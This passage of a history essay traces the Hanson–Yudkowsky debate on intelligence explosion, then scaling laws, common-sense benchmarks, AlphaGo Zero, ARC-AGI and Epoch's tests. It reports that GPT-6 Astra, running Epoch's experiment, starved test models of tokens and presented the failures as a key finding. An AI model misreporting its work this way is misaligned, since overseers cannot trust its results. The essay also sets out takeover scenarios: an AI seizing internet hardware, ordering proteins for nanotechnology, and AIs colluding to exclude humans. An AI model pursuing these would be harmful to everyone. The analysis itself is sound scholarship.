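| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | (1 + *t*/2)² | e^*t* | (1 − *t*/2)^(−2) |
| *y* at *t* = 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| *y* at *t* = 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| *y* at *t* = 10 | 36 | 22,026 | infinite at *t* = 2 |
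| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.41 times as long | the same | 0.71 times as long |

The three curves are still fairly close at *t* = 1 but later differ enormously, so early progress would be a poor guide to which one an AI was on. With *r* = 1.5, growth explodes. With *r* = 0.5, it neither explodes nor stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The same is true for every *r* between 0 and 1, where the solution is *y* = (1 + (1 − *r*)*t*)^(1/(1 − *r*)). In this family, the middle ground is therefore a wide range of values rather than a keyhole. A true fizzle requires the rate of progress to fall to zero, as it does when the compiler has nothing left to improve. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a later analysis, allows for this middle ground by defining recursive self-improvement to include cases where it only multiplies the speed of progress.

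Yudkowsky could reply that history rules out the low values of *r*. Feedback gives *r* = 1.5 if progress under a constant improver followed *t*^1.5, and *r* = 1 if it followed a straight line. An *r* below 1 requires progress that was already slowing before the feedback began, and he thought that progress in brains and technology had sped up. Exponential progress would lead to the fastest explosion. From the same starting point, d*y*/d*t* = e^*y* becomes infinite at about *t* = 0.37.

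This reply depends on what counts as progress. Economic output has grown exponentially, but Yudkowsky admitted in a postscript that he wasn't sure the same was true of knowledge. He doubted that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history. If knowledge grows more slowly than output, and knowledge is what improves an AI's design, *r* could be lower than he assumed.

He also had an argument that did not depend on *r*. A processor running at 2 gigahertz performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. That range is narrow on a scale from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, so he thought a takeoff would probably last less than a week or more than a century. The equation does not specify whether *t* is in hours or decades, and even a smooth curve could be too fast for people to respond to. But a century is over 5,000 times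 as long as a week, and the range looks narrow only if one takes the rest of the scale seriously. Chip factories and laboratory experiments take weeks to years, and if an AI depends on them, a takeoff on a human timescale would not be much of a coincidence.

Hanson compared the argument to a bad business plan. A company studies many models of demand for its product and finds that in nearly all of them demand grows either very slowly or very fast. In the fast models, a million-dollar investment earns billions, so the company argues that even a 0.1 percent chance that a fast model is correct justifies the investment. Hanson wrote that investors are right to be sceptical because very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions, however many models allow it. He added that ordinary economies are full of feedback loops. Cheaper transport, for example, lets people trade over longer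 distances and specialise more, including in improving transport. Dozens of such loops usually add up to ordinary exponential growth, so an explosion needs a loop much stronger than everything holding it back.

The two men never agreed on how strong that was. Yudkowsky suggested giving a system a sudden improvement and seeing how much it speeds up. He guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, they would double the power of their chips every 17 months instead of every 18. But if the engineers were emulations running on Intel's own chips, moving them to chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times faster. He counted only the second case as strong feedback. Hanson replied that he saw no clear dividing line for realistic cases between these extremes. He also noted that a chip expert who had commented on the post seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky's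 view that chip designers depended little on the latest chips.

### Brains, flaws and spare computers

In 1998 Hanson had argued that self-improvement would slow down because an AI would use the easiest ideas first. By 2008 Yudkowsky had answered with evidence from evolution. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and building it does not seem to take a thousand times as many genes. The last steps of human evolution also did not take ten times as long as the ones before. He concluded that natural selection, which has no insight, had not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence.

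Hanson thought a factor of four was far from enough to show this. The comparison also overstates the brain's contribution, because much of what people can do and chimpanzees can't depends on knowledge that people built up over thousands of generations. The comparison is better evidence that a modest change in a brain can make such accumulation possible than that each further change will bring an equally large gain.

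Yudkowsky thought there was plenty of room above the human level too. Signals in neurons travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and scientists spend much of their time on false leads and silly ideas. He estimated that correcting such flaws would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. A visible flaw is evidence that a better design exists, but it is little help in estimating how much work it would take to find one.

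Extra hardware could also set off a takeoff. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need 50 years to make the improvements it had already thought of. It might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or earn money to rent more. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the 50 years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on all the new machines. Human ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas an AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

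This argument works even if *r* is below 1, but it assumes that the AI starts on a small share of the hardware it could use. In a post on 3 December, Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that already used huge amounts of hardware, or gained little from more, might improve smoothly up to average human ability while its programmers did most of the work. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. He was firmer that, by his analysis, such an AI should not go on rising smoothly past very clever humans to slightly superhuman ability without an intelligence explosion. He also predicted that there would be no large population of specialised AIs that together could do everything people do while no single one could. These were some of his clearest predictions, because they described developments that people could observe before any takeoff.

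### Three jumps in growth

Hanson based his own forecast on his account of history, in which growth rates stay steady for long periods and then jump. The three most recent jumps came with the first humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In 2011 he said that growth had become a hundred or more times faster each time. He thought another jump was likely within about a century. The change would take a few years at most, and afterwards the world economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

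Astral Codex Ten's later retrospective, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual revolution in which each invention leads to the next over decades or centuries. This is fair to how he thought innovation works, but he also forecast an economy that doubles every month, which would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

In November 2008, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could extrapolate from these jumps without knowing what had caused them. He pointed out that computer chips had improved at a steady rate for decades, but human engineers had designed them. If the engineers thought a million times faster, the rate ought to change. He also reminded Hanson that house prices had recently fallen after a long rise.

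Hanson replied that he was using ideas from the economics of growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades, while Yudkowsky was using his own. He thought people should try new theories on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future, and he had tried Yudkowsky's this way in June. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, he reasoned, writing and science should have caused the great jumps in human growth. But few early farmers could write, and writing did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry had needed networks of specialists, which became possible only when the economy was large and dense enough.

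Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into the theory, which was about how quickly a process finds better designs, and that population or output might not follow for a long time. This defence protects the theory from Hanson's test but also makes the theory harder to support with historical evidence. Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson's own model was more damaging. Hanson's paper on economic growth with machine workers treated them as a cheaper supply of labour and did not consider minds faster than human ones. The basic method was well tested, but nobody had tested it on the kind of mind they were arguing about.

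### Twenty insights

On 7 December Hanson tried to reduce the dispute to two questions: how much an AI's ability depends on its architecture, and how quickly people or AIs could find ways to improve that architecture. He imagined twenty deep insights, each making the system twice as effective, which is just enough for the project to find the next one. Together they would multiply the system's ability by 2^20, or about a million, which Hanson wrote would be "nowhere near enough" to take over the world.

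Three days later Hanson estimated how much an AI would have to improve to overpower everyone in the world. He reasoned that, with around ten billion people alive, it would have to be about ten billion times as capable as one person. The AI would presumably start out far less capable than a person, so he guessed that its ability would have to grow by more than twenty factors of ten.

Yudkowsky instead expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point. From there it would need to improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million to develop nanotechnology, which would make the rest much easier. Hanson's twenty insights give a factor of a million, enough for the top of Yudkowsky's range, and seven would be enough for the bottom.

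Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed widely about total ability because they measured ability differently. Hanson used something like economic output, which adds up across people. Yudkowsky thought intelligence does not add up this way, since four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. An AI with a decisive weapon would not need to match the whole world's output, but it would have to build the weapon first. Yudkowsky suggested that it could order custom proteins from laboratories by mail and use them to make molecular machines. Hanson was struck by how intelligent this AI would have to be. A week-old box that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

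Hanson also asked for evidence that so many powerful insights existed, since in AI research he had seen countless variations on a few old architectures. In February 2010 he made the same point with a parody about cities. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because people wanted to be near the other people there, and nobody fully understood why the city worked so well. Hanson imagined geniuses who discovered a deep theory of cities, built a perfect one and spent the profits on conquering the world. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because a good city depends on getting many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds. The parody is a better argument against the sudden discovery of a deep theory than against rapid trial and error, because an AI project can install a new design on its computers whenever it likes, while a new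 city has to persuade millions of people to move there.

### Could AIs trade what they learned?

Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the idea of a fast takeoff, while Hanson objected to the idea of a local one. Hanson agreed that locality was "the real sticking point". He argued that if developers used common standards and shared much of their content, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead.

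Hanson thought the gains from major transitions were becoming more widely shared. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, because the two groups had little they could copy from or sell to each other. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and half from their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, but it still needed the rest of northern Europe to buy and supply goods. Hanson attributed the trend mainly to information becoming harder to keep secret, partly because people shared more standards.

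Yudkowsky expected AIs to be more like the first humans, because he doubted that AIs with different designs could easily trade knowledge. Even two copies of the same program would need a special language to exchange the concepts they had formed. In 2008 the builders of a new chess program could get a database of past games, but they could not get another program's understanding of chess. Improvements to code were also hard to share, and only a few algorithms ever came into general use. AIs that could understand and adapt each other's improvements would already be able to do AI research, and he thought a takeoff would have begun by then.

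Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on a few. His examples were steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, which once competed with the designs that now seem obvious. If AI followed the same course, the lack of trade in 2008 was a sign that the field was young.

Yudkowsky's argument also creates a problem for his scenario. An AI that changes its architecture has to carry its knowledge over into the new design or relearn it. It knows both designs, and it can make small changes that leave most of its knowledge usable. But the more radical the redesign, the more this transfer resembles a trade of knowledge between two different AIs. A rival can also avoid the problem by copying the whole program, so how far the gains stay local depends partly on how well the project guards its computers.

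A slower takeoff makes Yudkowsky's scenario more dependent on secrecy. On 11 December he wrote that his core argument did not require a one-week takeoff and would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

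### What would happen to everyone else

Yudkowsky did not think people would be safe even if AIs shared their gains widely. Because human brains can't install new code, he compared humanity to a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. Hanson expected people to survive as owners of property. He argued that AIs would need laws and institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be hard to exterminate humans without threatening those institutions. He also thought the AI economy would be so large that even a tiny share would be plenty for people to live on. Yudkowsky replied that AIs able to inspect each other's code could easily agree to cut humans out of the system.

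Hanson also worried that describing a technology as one that a single winner will control could by itself make the prediction come true, because it gives each side a reason to hoard its discoveries and prepare for war. Yudkowsky thought this depended on the technology. If progress is smooth, nobody takes over even without sharing. If it is somewhat steep, one project can pull ahead unless they all share, so people's expectations matter. But if a single discovery can put its owner far above everyone else, a project might share everything until it makes that discovery and still have the option of taking over. He placed nanotechnology in the middle group and AI in the last. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky needed a very good argument to show that AI was so different from every earlier technology, and said he had not yet heard one.

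Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different practical conclusions. Hanson suggested that projects buy shares in each other, carry insurance against harm and test their AIs during development. Yudkowsky thought tests on a weak AI could not show what it would value after a billion changes to its own code. He wanted a mathematical guarantee that its goals would stay the same, but said he did not yet know how to provide one.

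### The debate at Jane Street, 2011

When the two men met in New York in June 2011, Yudkowsky described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team finds some deep insights, combines them with published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson thought there was only a small chance that this was right, but he was glad people were working on it. He compared the team to a James Bond villain on a private island, or to Jules Verne's Captain Nemo, who develops submarines and undersea cities with only a few helpers. He said real inventors had hardly ever gained that sort of lead over the rest of the world.

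Yudkowsky replied that AI projects did not look like parts of a shared economy. They used some published code but wrote most of their own, and he saw no sign that this put them at a disadvantage. He compared them to species, which share genes only among their own members. Hanson repeated that a machine in a basement would start far behind unless it could inherit what people already knew.

Yudkowsky then argued from the size of the human genome that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which he thought at least 90 percent was junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights as important as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and said that this number came more from intuition than from measurement.

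The genome puts a limit on how much built-in design a human mind needs. But a tenth of 750 megabytes is 75 megabytes, or about 25,000 pages of text, which is room for far more than ten insights. That figure also excludes everything people learn after birth.

In 2013 Yudkowsky's institute published the debate as a book, together with his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The returns on reinvestment he discussed in the paper correspond to *r* in the simple equation above. The debate had not produced a measurement of *r*.

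## Neural networks learn common sense from data, 2012–2026

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that recognised objects in photographs better than any earlier program. Networks with many layers were an old idea that faster computers and larger collections of examples had made practical. Researchers had usually written code to pick out edges and other features of an image, then trained a statistical learner on the results. The new network learned the features too. Researchers soon built networks that learned features from speech and text, and by the end of the decade networks trained on text could answer questions that Lenat had thought word statistics could not settle.

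### Predicting the next word

Most language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the program computes a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0 if *p* is 1, 0.69 if *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. Backpropagation then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The toy learner in the opening section followed the same rule with four weights and two possible endings.

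Nobody tells the model what a glass is, but knowing about glasses lowers the loss. Suppose the text is "She turned the full glass upside down, and the water", and the next word is "spilled". With made-up probabilities, the loss might fall like this as the model learns more:

| What the model has learned | Probability of "spilled" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| How often each word occurs | 0.00001 | 11.5 |
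| That a verb probably comes next | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| What water usually does in sentences | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| What happens to water in an upturned glass | 0.5 | 0.7 |

IBM's word-counting model of 1990 could have managed the first two steps. For the last step, a neural network needs something that does the same job as the hand-written rule about open containers, because "upside down" has to change its prediction and "upright" must not. The network could memorise this sentence, but most sentences it processes are new, so it predicts better with weights that work for many sentences.

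Training on text can also teach a model facts that writers leave out. A novelist rarely explains that water runs out of an upturned glass, but may well mention the wet carpet afterwards, and a model that has learned the unstated fact will better predict that mention. The Cyc team had to look for such facts one encyclopedia article at a time.

### The scaling law

Most language models since 2018 have used the transformer, a network architecture from 2017 in which each position in a text can draw directly on all the earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that test scores then kept rising for years with no further change of architecture, only because developers used more text and computation.

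Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.052), where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about 600,000 times as much. Such increases are expensive, but a company could estimate the resulting loss before paying for them.

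In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected this work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Kaplan's group had extrapolated from the early stages of training runs, which made large networks trained on little text look better than they were. Hoffmann's group fitted a new equation to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average loss per token.
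- N is the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can predict a stranger's name from the words "my name is".
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a network of limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having a limited amount of text.

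The fit gave A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. Hoffmann's group then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's network term is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 ≈ 406.4 / 4,870 ≈ 0.083, and its text term is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 410.7 / 2,520 ≈ 0.163. The table compares Chinchilla with two imaginary models. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the second model needs the same compute as Chinchilla and the third needs a hundred times as much.

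| Parameters | Tokens | Network term | Text term | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.052 | 0.241 | 0.293 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 |

The second model has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but does worse because it has too little training text for its size, a fault shared by most large models of the time. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) summarises the practical lesson as increasing parameters and tokens almost equally. The third model shows that a hundredfold increase in computation halves the loss above E.

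Lenat and Feigenbaum had to build most of Cyc to find out whether its learning would take off, whereas developers of language models could first measure the curve on small networks. But the equation predicts only the loss. Going from the first row of the table to the third raises the probability of the right token by about 13 percent on average, but one cannot tell from this figure whether the model can now pass a chemistry exam. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that the loss can be an imperfect guide to performance on actual tasks, which is why Hoffmann's group also tested their models on a range of tasks.

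### Trophies and suitcases

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made of paired sentences. He called them Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. One of the best known goes like this:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

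The program has to decide what "it" refers to: the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Both sentences have the same grammar, so the answer seems to require knowing that a thing must be smaller than its container. A program that always chooses the first noun gets one sentence of each pair right and scores 50 percent. Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators has the same form.

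For several years, programs did no better than guessing. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first result above chance to 2018, when a system got 57.1 percent of the original 285 examples right. A year later, researchers fine-tuned a language model called RoBERTa by training it further on similar problems, and it scored 90.1 percent, about as well as people do. OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored about 88 percent in 2020 without fine-tuning.

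In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accepted that the test had been beaten. One of the five authors was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of neural networks.

High scores do not prove that the models had common sense, however. Some schemas contain surface cues. In "The hammer broke the mirror because it was so fragile," a program could choose the mirror without knowing anything about breaking, because "fragile" occurs near "mirror" in text far more often than near "hammer". A person writing schemas can throw out the obvious cases, but is unlikely to notice every association that a network can find in billions of words. The original schemas were also on a public web page, so they might have been in the training data of models trained on the web. Some researchers proposed making programs explain their answers, but such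 questions are harder to write, and examiners would have to interpret free-form explanations.

Lenat was wrong to expect that resolving such sentences would require hand-written facts. The models either relied on cues, in which case word statistics were enough for many of these sentences, or had learned something about sizes and containers from text.

### Asking a model for facts

A Winograd schema tests common sense indirectly. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced a more direct test, called LAMA. The researchers took facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, the form that hand-built knowledge bases use, and turned each into a sentence with a missing word. The model ranked a fixed list of words by how well they filled the gap, and the researchers checked how high it ranked the right one. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that BERT-large,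 a Google model from 2018, recalled facts roughly as well as systems trained specifically to extract them from text.

The models' answers depended on how the question was worded. According to *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), a model that fails to complete "Obama is a ___ by profession" might succeed with "Obama worked as a ___". A LAMA score is therefore a lower bound on the facts a model has learned. The test could also mark right answers wrong. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that "birds have ___" has several right answers, such as legs and eyes, but the test expected only one.

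It is harder to tell whether a neural network has learned a fact than whether Cyc contains it, because anyone can look up an assertion in Cyc's knowledge base, while a network may produce the same fact in one context and not in another. The training method also encourages models to make things up. When a text is about to state an obscure person's birthday, predicting a plausible date gets a lower loss than predicting an admission of ignorance, because texts that introduce a birthday usually go on to give one. Cyc would find no answer if the birthday were missing from its knowledge base. Developers train models further to reduce such errors.

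The models of 2026 have far more knowledge than BERT, but they still do not always apply it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Astra had to test other models, but it allowed them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If asked, Astra could probably have explained that a run cut short is weak evidence of a model's ability, but it did not apply this to its own experiment, much as BERT could fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another.

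### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go without studying any human games. It improved by repeating four steps:

1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. A search program follows the most promising moves several turns ahead, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's first guess.
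3. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its first guesses are closer to the moves the search preferred and its estimates are closer to the actual result.
4. The better network guides the next search.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played better than any human. It was stronger than the earlier AlphaGo and also simpler, since the earlier program had used two networks and learned first from expert games.

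Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson, for three main reasons. First, DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a better player. Second, a single laboratory had pulled ahead without buying specialised parts from an economy of AI companies. Third, Go programs had never come close to beating a professional, yet within about two years they were far better than all of them, and this had not required an AI that redesigned itself. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against such quick progress, because reality had turned out more extreme than his position.

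Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. These are large concessions, because a program can't learn medicine that way. Lenat's warning about the limits of simulators does not apply to Go, because a program can simulate the game exactly from its rules.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that far outperformed people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He thought AlphaGo Zero was another such tool and deserved praise, but he doubted that it was the last one needed, or even close to the last. In his experience, programmers solved most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, in which the details mattered more than the architecture. He wanted to know whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world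 across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He thought average progress across all those tasks had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

Two months later, DeepMind used nearly the same method for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The method was therefore more general than Hanson's comparison with sorting suggests, although DeepMind trained a separate, specialized network for each game.

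A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said they would change their mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. Language models soon provided much of this evidence. From 2019 to 2024, developers improved them mainly by enlarging the same basic design, and a single network could translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had been surprised by how little architectural complexity such general systems needed. He also saw that this changed his forecast, because if ordinary scaling could take a system past the human level without self-improvement, it was more plausible that AI would spend some time at levels short of superintelligence.

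### Where the human knowledge went

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results), drew a general rule from this kind of history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI programs because it helps at first and is satisfying, but that progress eventually stops and a method that uses much more computation overtakes theirs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Many chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and were dismayed in 1997 when the world champion lost to a machine that relied on massive search. Search and learning seemed to Sutton to be the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and AlphaGo Zero used both.

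Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is close to what Lenat and Hanson believed. But while Lenat had concluded that people should write those contents down, Sutton concluded that they were endless and that people should build only the methods for a machine to find them.

Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that people were still putting knowledge into AI systems, but in different places. In networks that label photographs, for example, engineers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so the network did not have to learn it. (Sutton mentions the same design feature but treats it as minor.) Engineers also chose the training method, and people collected and labelled the pictures. Brooks called the claim that such a system succeeded without human knowledge "sleight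 of hand".

Neural networks still lacked other knowledge. Brooks described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. No person would do this, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network could not use this fact, since the colour of a pixel depends on the light as well as on the object. Brooks thought that adding millions of pictures of signs in different lights would just be another way of building the knowledge in.

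Brooks's remaining objections were about the resources neural networks need. A child can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from millions. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a brain uses 20. Single chips were also no longer improving at the old rate, so Brooks thought Sutton was relying on a trend that was ending.

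Language models support parts of both arguments. When a model is trained only to predict the next word, nobody has to supply the labels that Brooks emphasised, because the next word is already in the text. The same network design also works for both chemistry and cookery, and this approach takes much less work per fact than Cyc did. But people wrote the text, so a language model depends on the kind of human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero discarded. Brooks was also right that the biggest models would be too expensive for a university department. His doubts about cheaper computing mattered less than he expected, because companies kept increasing computation by buying more chips.

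Since about 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, using problems whose answers a program can check. This training again requires human work. The ARC Prize Foundation writes that collecting the knowledge and building the checking programs for a new field is expensive. Someone has to decide which fields are worth the expense, much as Cyc's managers had to decide what to encode next.

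### Puzzles without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests measure learning from a few examples, the ability Brooks discussed. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed them, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. In the first version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

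Better text prediction alone did not enable larger language models to solve this test. The foundation reports that models without extra reasoning still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026. Scores rose when OpenAI and others introduced models that reason before answering. This counts against the simplest reading of the scaling law, in which a lower loss eventually brings every ability. Later scores on the first two versions are harder to interpret. Google's Gemini 3 once referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC puzzles assign to numbers, though neither ARC nor the colours appeared in its instructions. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

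ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Players have to work out the rules and the goal of each game themselves. The games require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things fall and bounce, and they exclude letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players score higher if they use fewer actions, so blind trial and error does badly. Human testers could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored under 1 percent.

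Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the test, as Greg Kamradt reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The score depended heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, which is the same for all companies, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The alternative is an adapter for each company's models that also preserves their earlier reasoning between moves. These scores come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

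| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect for an earlier model. The two settings kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. Human players remember their earlier reasoning, so the adapter seems a fair test of what the whole system can do. The standard setup is better for comparing models.

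When given a new game, Astra also wrote down the rules as short logical statements, invented a shorthand for tracking the pieces, and planned with these notes. In effect, a system that had learned everything from data was building a small knowledge base for each game, an approach Lenat would have recognised. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed its use of symbols but wrote that nobody knew how robust the ability was and that success on ARC did not prove general intelligence.

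Small teams have done well on these tests too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on a free Chinese language model, which Frieder compressed to run on a few graphics processors without internet access. In the games, the agents tried a few actions at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful bits of code in files. The system scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. Frieder attributed the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component. This resembles Hanson's picture of complicated combinations of simple tools. But the most important tool was a language model that someone else had trained, and the agents could not have formed a sensible guess about a game without it.

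### Real work in November 2026

Most jobs are harder to mark than puzzles with a definite solution, so Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards it sets for employees. In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. This score does not measure how close they are to replacing a person, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined jobs such as coding than at picking up a style from examples, and better at suggesting promising research directions than at planning workable experiments. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its graphics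 and asked for a new one, the model included far too much information, while a human designer produced a simple chart.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, so the results may not hold for other kinds of office work.

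The same generation of models has done things that no employee of Epoch could do. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick calling Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning a general intelligence with very uneven abilities.

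The ARC Prize Foundation considers the term "jagged" imprecise. In its account, models can automate a field when they have learned enough about it and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. A program can check a proof line by line, for example, but can't reliably judge whether a chart is clear. The foundation finds it strange that models need to learn so much about a field, because it thinks human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. But Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued in 1987 that a program reasons well only where it has a great deal of knowledge. The performance of language models in 2026 fits that claim better than it fits their plan to supply the knowledge by hand.

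## What became of Cyc and of hand-built knowledge, 1995–2026

After Cyc left MCC in 1995, Cycorp paid for further work on it by selling its services to government agencies, drug companies, banks and hospitals. The company stayed small and published little. Its staff kept entering common-sense knowledge by hand, while Lenat continued to predict that Cyc would soon learn by reading.

### Contracts

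*Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) described Cyc's staff of 65, including about 20 philosophers. Cyc's backers by then included the Defense Department, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Paul Allen. In July 1998 the Pentagon had given Cyc and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of data to encode, then a series of complicated strategic questions to answer. Cycorp said that Cyc scored better than all the others combined, and the Pentagon made it the core of a new research programme. This result was much better than Cyc's third place out of three in Project Halo a few years later, but the only account of the scores came from Cycorp.

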